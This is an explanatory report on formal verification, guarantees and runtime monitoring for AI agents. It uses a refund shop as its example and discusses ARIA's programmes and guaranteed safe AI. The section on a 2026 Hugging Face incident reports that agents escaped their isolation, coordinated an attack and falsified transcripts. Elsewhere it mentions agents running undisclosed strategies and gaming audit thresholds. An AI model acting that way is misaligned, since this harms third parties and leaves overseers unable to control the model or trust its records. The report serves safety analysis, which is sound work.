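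The scoring favoured this result, because a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one. Glass also chose the nine strategies, seven of which reward some form of cooperation. The game assumes that every player follows the strategy it has published. A real buyer could publish a cooperative strategy and run a selfish one, so the method still needs attestation or something like it.

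Binding agreements may be more useful than readable strategies. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., 2026) studied four ways of sustaining cooperation between language models in games including the prisoner's dilemma. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that all the models defected without any of these mechanisms. Contracts and mediation worked best, ahead of repeated play and reputation.

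### Practical attempts in 2026

ARIA's programme has the broadest aims. It plans to fund open-source tools that let agents negotiate and enforce agreements, and fundamental research on security. It also plans an "Arena" in which agents from different teams compete. The Arena will score agents on whether they complete their tasks and obey their security policies while other entrants try to make them break those policies. This will test agents' behaviour rather than prove anything about them, although some of the planned tools would verify programs and computations. ARIA promises several million pounds in prizes. It was only just releasing its first call for proposals when it published this version of its thesis in February 2026, so the document describes plans, not results. This version also dropped game theory for AI as a core pillar of the research agenda, though ARIA still lists the ability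 to read and simulate other agents' code among the advantages it wants to explore.

Albayaydh and Zhao's software sits between two agents that communicate through A2A and checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before passing it on. For example, it can reject an offer made out of turn or stop a sealed bid from reaching other bidders early. It can't check whether an offer is wise or a bid is honest, because that depends on what the agent privately values.

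The experiment used two small Llama models, with 30 trials per condition. Two agents divided two goods that they valued differently, so an even split gave only 75% of the best possible joint value.

| Model | Average share of best value, unchecked | Average share, checked | Standard deviation, unchecked | Standard deviation, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 78.2% | 15.2 points | 8.3 points |
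| Llama 4 Scout | 83.5% | 82.8% | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |

Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that checking made both models' results more consistent. The evidence for this is reasonable for the smaller model, but chance could easily explain the larger model's gain in consistency. Chance could also explain the changes in both models' averages.

They also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. The bidder with the highest value won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was truthful in all 30 trials, but the smaller model's was truthful in only one, so a proof that truthful bidding is optimal doesn't ensure that an agent will bid truthfully. The false bids did no harm here. They ranged from 75 to 100, and any bid above the second bidder's value of 65 would have won at the same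 price if the other bidders were truthful. A third task, in which three agents had to divide up jobs, produced one agreement in 24 attempts, partly because of a flaw in the experiment's design.

*Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems* (Li, Cai and Bai, 2026) describes a system that verifies agents' credentials to decide which of them may join a shared medical task. An authority such as a hospital signs each agent's credential, a profile of its identity, its capabilities and the rules it must follow. A program on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls) checks that the authority is approved and that the credential hasn't expired or been revoked. The system then compares the agent's capabilities and rules with what the task requires.

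The system rejected all 11 attacks in the test, including expired credentials and false claims about capabilities. The comparison system accepted all of them, but it had no checks on capabilities or policies. Authorising an agent took under a millisecond on a local test network with up to 50 agents. The public Ethereum blockchain takes about 12 seconds just to add a block.

Li, Cai and Bai describe their check as a condition of entry, not a guarantee about an admitted agent's recommendations. The system shows only that an authority has vouched for an agent, which is weaker than their claim that agents can "prove semantic competence". The fingerprints stored on the blockchain cover the names of an agent's capabilities and policies, not its code. If the shop admitted customer agents this way, a buyer could obtain a credential for one program and then run another. Adding an attested hash of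 the program to the credential would prevent this, but the authority would then have to issue a new credential after every software update.

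## When a proof's assumptions fail

Suppose the shop has proofs of all four requirements, and a secure chip confirms that the shop is running the proved programs. The shop can still lose money, because each proof depends on assumptions about everything around those programs. If an assumption is false, the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the shop.

### What the refund proofs take for granted

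Four assumptions matter most:

- **The agents can act only through the channels in the model.** The check of R4 misses any fraud that uses an action the developers forgot to list, such as editing the ledger through a database tool.
- **Tools do what their descriptions say.** Suppose the payment agent uses a tool that looks up whether a payment has arrived. After an update by its supplier, the tool also resends payments that seem stuck. The agent still orders each payment once, but the shop pays some of them twice.
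- **Identities are genuine.** The ledger recognises the approver by a secret key. A thief who steals the key can approve claims, and the payment agent will pay them.
- **The checker has no bugs.** The faulty results in the 2026 neural network competition show that this assumption is not a formality.

If a guarantee needs 20 independent assumptions, and each is true with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. That leaves about an 18% chance that the proof doesn't apply. The shop might still avoid a loss, since a false assumption doesn't always lead to one. For the proof to apply with probability 0.99, each assumption would have to be true with probability about 0.9995.

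Assumptions are often not independent. A thief with one administrator's password could forge identities, alter a tool and open a new channel. The probability that all 20 assumptions hold is 0.82 if their failures are independent, 0.80 (1 − 20 × 0.01) if no two ever fail together, and 0.99 if they always fail together.

Backups also help less when they can fail for the same reason as the original, just as a judge doesn't help if it accepts the same forged receipts as the approver. Grosvenor and colleagues report that in nuclear control systems, the main concern of this kind is a software fault that every identical copy shares, and that the established defence is to design the copies differently. Running one proved program on three servers protects the shop against a broken server, but not against a false assumption in the proof.

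### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some of these details may be wrong, because METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the data.

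A proof that assumed the agents were isolated would not have covered any of these messages. Even a correct proof that no agent could do serious harm by itself could have failed to rule out serious harm by 700 agents that shared what they learned. METR found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

The incident also shows how one false assumption can undermine another. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually ones whose task was accidentally impossible, so a mistake about the tasks contributed to the failure of isolation. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Anyone who used those transcripts to check other assumptions would have been relying on records that the agents could alter.

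Proving properties that don't require isolation is safer. The ATL check of R4 lets the customer agent and the approver coordinate perfectly, so a secret channel between them can't invalidate it. But the check assumes that the payment agent follows its program. If the payment agent were a language model that the other two could persuade to join them, the shop would need to check a coalition of all three. That coalition could probably force an undeserved payment, unless code outside its control has to release the money.

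### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious programme for connecting proofs to the world is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in safety-critical AI. They propose a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
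- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

A verifier can check many properties without a world model. One example is "Never order a payment for an unapproved claim", which concerns only what the payment agent's program does. The verifier also needs a model of banks, couriers and kettles to check "Never leave a buyer out of pocket for a faulty kettle", because that property depends on what happens after the program acts.

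Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Simulators that are learned from data and that nobody can inspect rank near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have audited rank higher, followed by models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top, developers need no world model because they have proved the property for every possible world. The ledger proof of R2 approaches this level in one respect, because it holds whatever answer the language model gives, but it still assumes that the bank won't execute an order twice.

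They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. Instead, they suggest specifying a set of things people might do and proving the system safe for each, without estimating how likely each one is. The proof of R1 treats buyers this way by allowing a buyer to file any claim at any time.

A guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the model. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 claims a day and its model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong about each. The guaranteed probability is then 99% for a day but under 3% for a year.

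Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. If the shop did this daily, each day's guarantee would be strong, but the risk over a year would fall only if the daily check found and corrected errors in the model.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also contributed to that paper, made stronger claims in 2023. They called provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They want chips that run only programs with safety proofs, and drones and DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without such proofs. Their main argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible.

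A proof only shows that a violation is impossible *in the formal model*. An AI that finds an action missing from that model can cause harm without contradicting the theorem, and a more intelligent AI is more likely to find one.

### The critics' argument

Critics, including engineers who use formal methods, reject these hopes, at least for the near future. Their argument has four main premises:

1. A proof concerns a mathematical model, so a guarantee about the world requires an adequate model of everything relevant to it.
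2. For the most serious dangers, this includes human bodies and minds, which nobody can model adequately.
3. Even an adequate model needs data about the starting conditions, and nobody can measure these in enough detail.
4. Someone must also confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, and that nobody has tampered with it.

They conclude that developers can at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. AI that finds proofs quickly would not change this, because the difficulty lies in the models and measurements.

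The first premise is hard to dispute and matches how engineers use formal verification today. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the computer design that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out certain design errors, but not a defective transistor or a failure elsewhere in the landing.

### People and biology

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that screens DNA sequences before a machine makes them. The AI would verify that the risk of each sequence having harmful uses is below a conservative limit. To do this for an unfamiliar sequence, it would need to predict what the sequence might do in a human body.

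Biologists are far from being able to make such predictions. A leading cell simulation of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple bacterial cell. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the required knowledge to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Minds may be even harder to model than bodies. To prove that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone, developers would have to know who will read it and where those readers might repost it.

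One reply is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof requires a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the human body. The guarantee would be valuable, although it would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. The critics' objection about biology therefore refutes the broad proposal but largely doesn't apply to this one.

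Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. This reply is weaker, because such an AI needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way. A verifier needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try, and needs it before the AI acts.

### Starting conditions

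Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells that have to be measured. Biological measurements can produce a lot of data. In 2024, researchers at Google and their collaborators published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, that took up 1.4 petabytes.

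But a proof can work without exact measurements if it covers every starting state that fits the available ones. For example, a pendulum released from rest at most 10 centimetres above its lowest point will never swing higher than 10 centimetres above that point, wherever exactly it started.

Checking every state that fits the measurements works well if all those states lead to acceptable outcomes. With a drug, the measurements may fit both a patient who will recover and one who will die, so a verifier that considers every possibility would reject the drug. If the verifier reports a probability instead, the upper bound it can prove on the probability of harm may be too high to be useful, such as a 1% chance that a synthesis machine makes a dangerous product.

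### Whether the proof matches the machine

A mathematical proof is easy to share because anyone can check it. Checking that a physical machine matches the proof is much harder. Hardware attestation can identify the loaded program, but it can't detect every manufacturing defect or hidden circuit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

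Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending verification to the hardware, for example with devices that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. This makes attacks harder, but the tamper detector is also a physical device that may fail. Inspections would help too, although companies may refuse outsiders the access that thorough inspections require.

A more general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing a self-driving car over a million miles, for example, assumes that other drivers will keep behaving as they did in the tests, but they may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars. Writing assumptions down is worthwhile because other people can then challenge them, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

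### Monitoring assumptions

Developers can also check assumptions while a system runs and switch to a safe alternative when an assumption fails. Grosvenor and colleagues trace this idea to the Simplex architecture of 2001. In Simplex, an unverified controller runs the system until the system nears the edge of its safe range, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over. The shop could monitor its four main assumptions similarly.

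| Assumption | Possible sign that it is false | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agents act only through modelled channels | A record changes without a matching action in the log | Freeze the affected claims |
| Tools do what their descriptions say | The bank statement shows a payment that the ledger doesn't | Stop using the tool |
| Identities are genuine | Approvals arrive from an unknown computer | Replace the key and have a person review recent approvals |
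| The checker has no bugs | A separately written checker rejects the proof | Keep the previous version of the program |

If monitoring catches 90% of failures before they do harm, the chance of an unnoticed failure falls from 1% to 0.1% per assumption. With 20 independent assumptions, the probability that none fails unnoticed rises from about 0.82 to 0.98.

Some signs appear too late, however. A bank statement shows a double payment only after the money has left, so the shop can prevent the next one but not the first. Other failures, such as a thief using a stolen key from the approver's computer, leave no sign. The shop could train a network to spot unusual behaviour, but Grosvenor and colleagues warn that networks' estimates of their own uncertainty get worse when conditions change. The Hugging Face transcripts show why a monitor should use records that the agents can't edit.

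The safe alternative needs its own proof, based on weaker assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous, so a backup has to bring the car to a safe state. Freezing all payments would preserve R1 and R2, but some buyers might not get an answer by the R3 deadline. A malicious buyer could trigger the freeze to overwhelm the shop's staff.

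*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models whose errors developers can measure. An agent could then detect and correct departures from its specification as conditions change. The paper cites early results for parts of this approach but presents the whole as a vision for future research.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

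ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, the largest test of these ideas described here, has changed course. It has a budget of £59 million, according to its web page. It started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy and supply chains. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

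In late 2025, the programme dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work because ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). It later cancelled a planned second round of projects involving physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application.

In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine. The programme is therefore funding ways to find hidden assumptions and to monitor whether observations still fit a model. How a recipient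 can know that a proof concerns the system they are dealing with remains an open problem.

The programme has produced few public results for judging the dispute. Its researchers studying medicine supply chains have interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models, and they are working with industrial partners. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to securing code on Android phones. ARIA's page describes these goals but no results.

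ARIA says it shifted from physical systems to software because AI advanced faster than expected and made cybersecurity urgent. It cancelled the second round before anyone had attempted those projects, so the shift doesn't show that they would have failed. But the programme will now produce less evidence about whether strong guarantees can extend to the physical world.

### Where each side is strongest

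The case for guarantees is strongest for software, access permissions and cryptography, where people design the system and can define its behaviour exactly. Ammann cites a US defence programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Even critics tend to support such work. *Formal Verification is Overrated* favours verified software but argues that it cannot replace other research on AI safety.

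The critics' argument is strongest for biology, persuasion and general-purpose advice, where harm depends on bodies and minds. Machines such as cars and power grids are an intermediate case. Engineers have good equations for many of the machines' parts, but not for the people who use them, and sensors can misread the surroundings.

In the refund system, the shop can prove a lot about its ledger. But whether a payment is undeserved depends on what happened in someone's kitchen, which the shop can only infer from photos, receipts and returned goods.

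### Other people's agents

A buyer's agent is harder to model than a courier or a bank because it can respond to the shop's rules. If the shop audits claims above £100, agents may learn to file claims for £99, and the shop's old data will no longer describe their behaviour. The aircraft networks failed to prevent some collisions even when the intruder flew straight, whereas a buyer's agent may change its behaviour as soon as it learns how the shop reacts.

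Separate buyers may also behave alike. If thousands of them use an agent from the same company, one update could change thousands of claims at once. A shop that treated those buyers as independent would badly underestimate the chance of a sudden rise in claims.

For R1 and R2, the shop can assume that such agents may do anything, so it doesn't have to predict them. This assumption isn't enough to prove that a negotiation will end in agreement, because an agent may refuse every offer.

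To prove more, the shop has to assume something about the buyer's agent, such as that it will accept any offer above a certain amount. The buyer's agent may need a similar assumption about the shop. If each side changes its behaviour in response to the other, both assumptions can become false even though they were true when the owners wrote them.

The shop can sometimes replace such an assumption with a deadline in its own code, after which a person takes over the claim. A proof that every claim moves forward then depends on the shop's clock and staff rather than on the buyer's agent.
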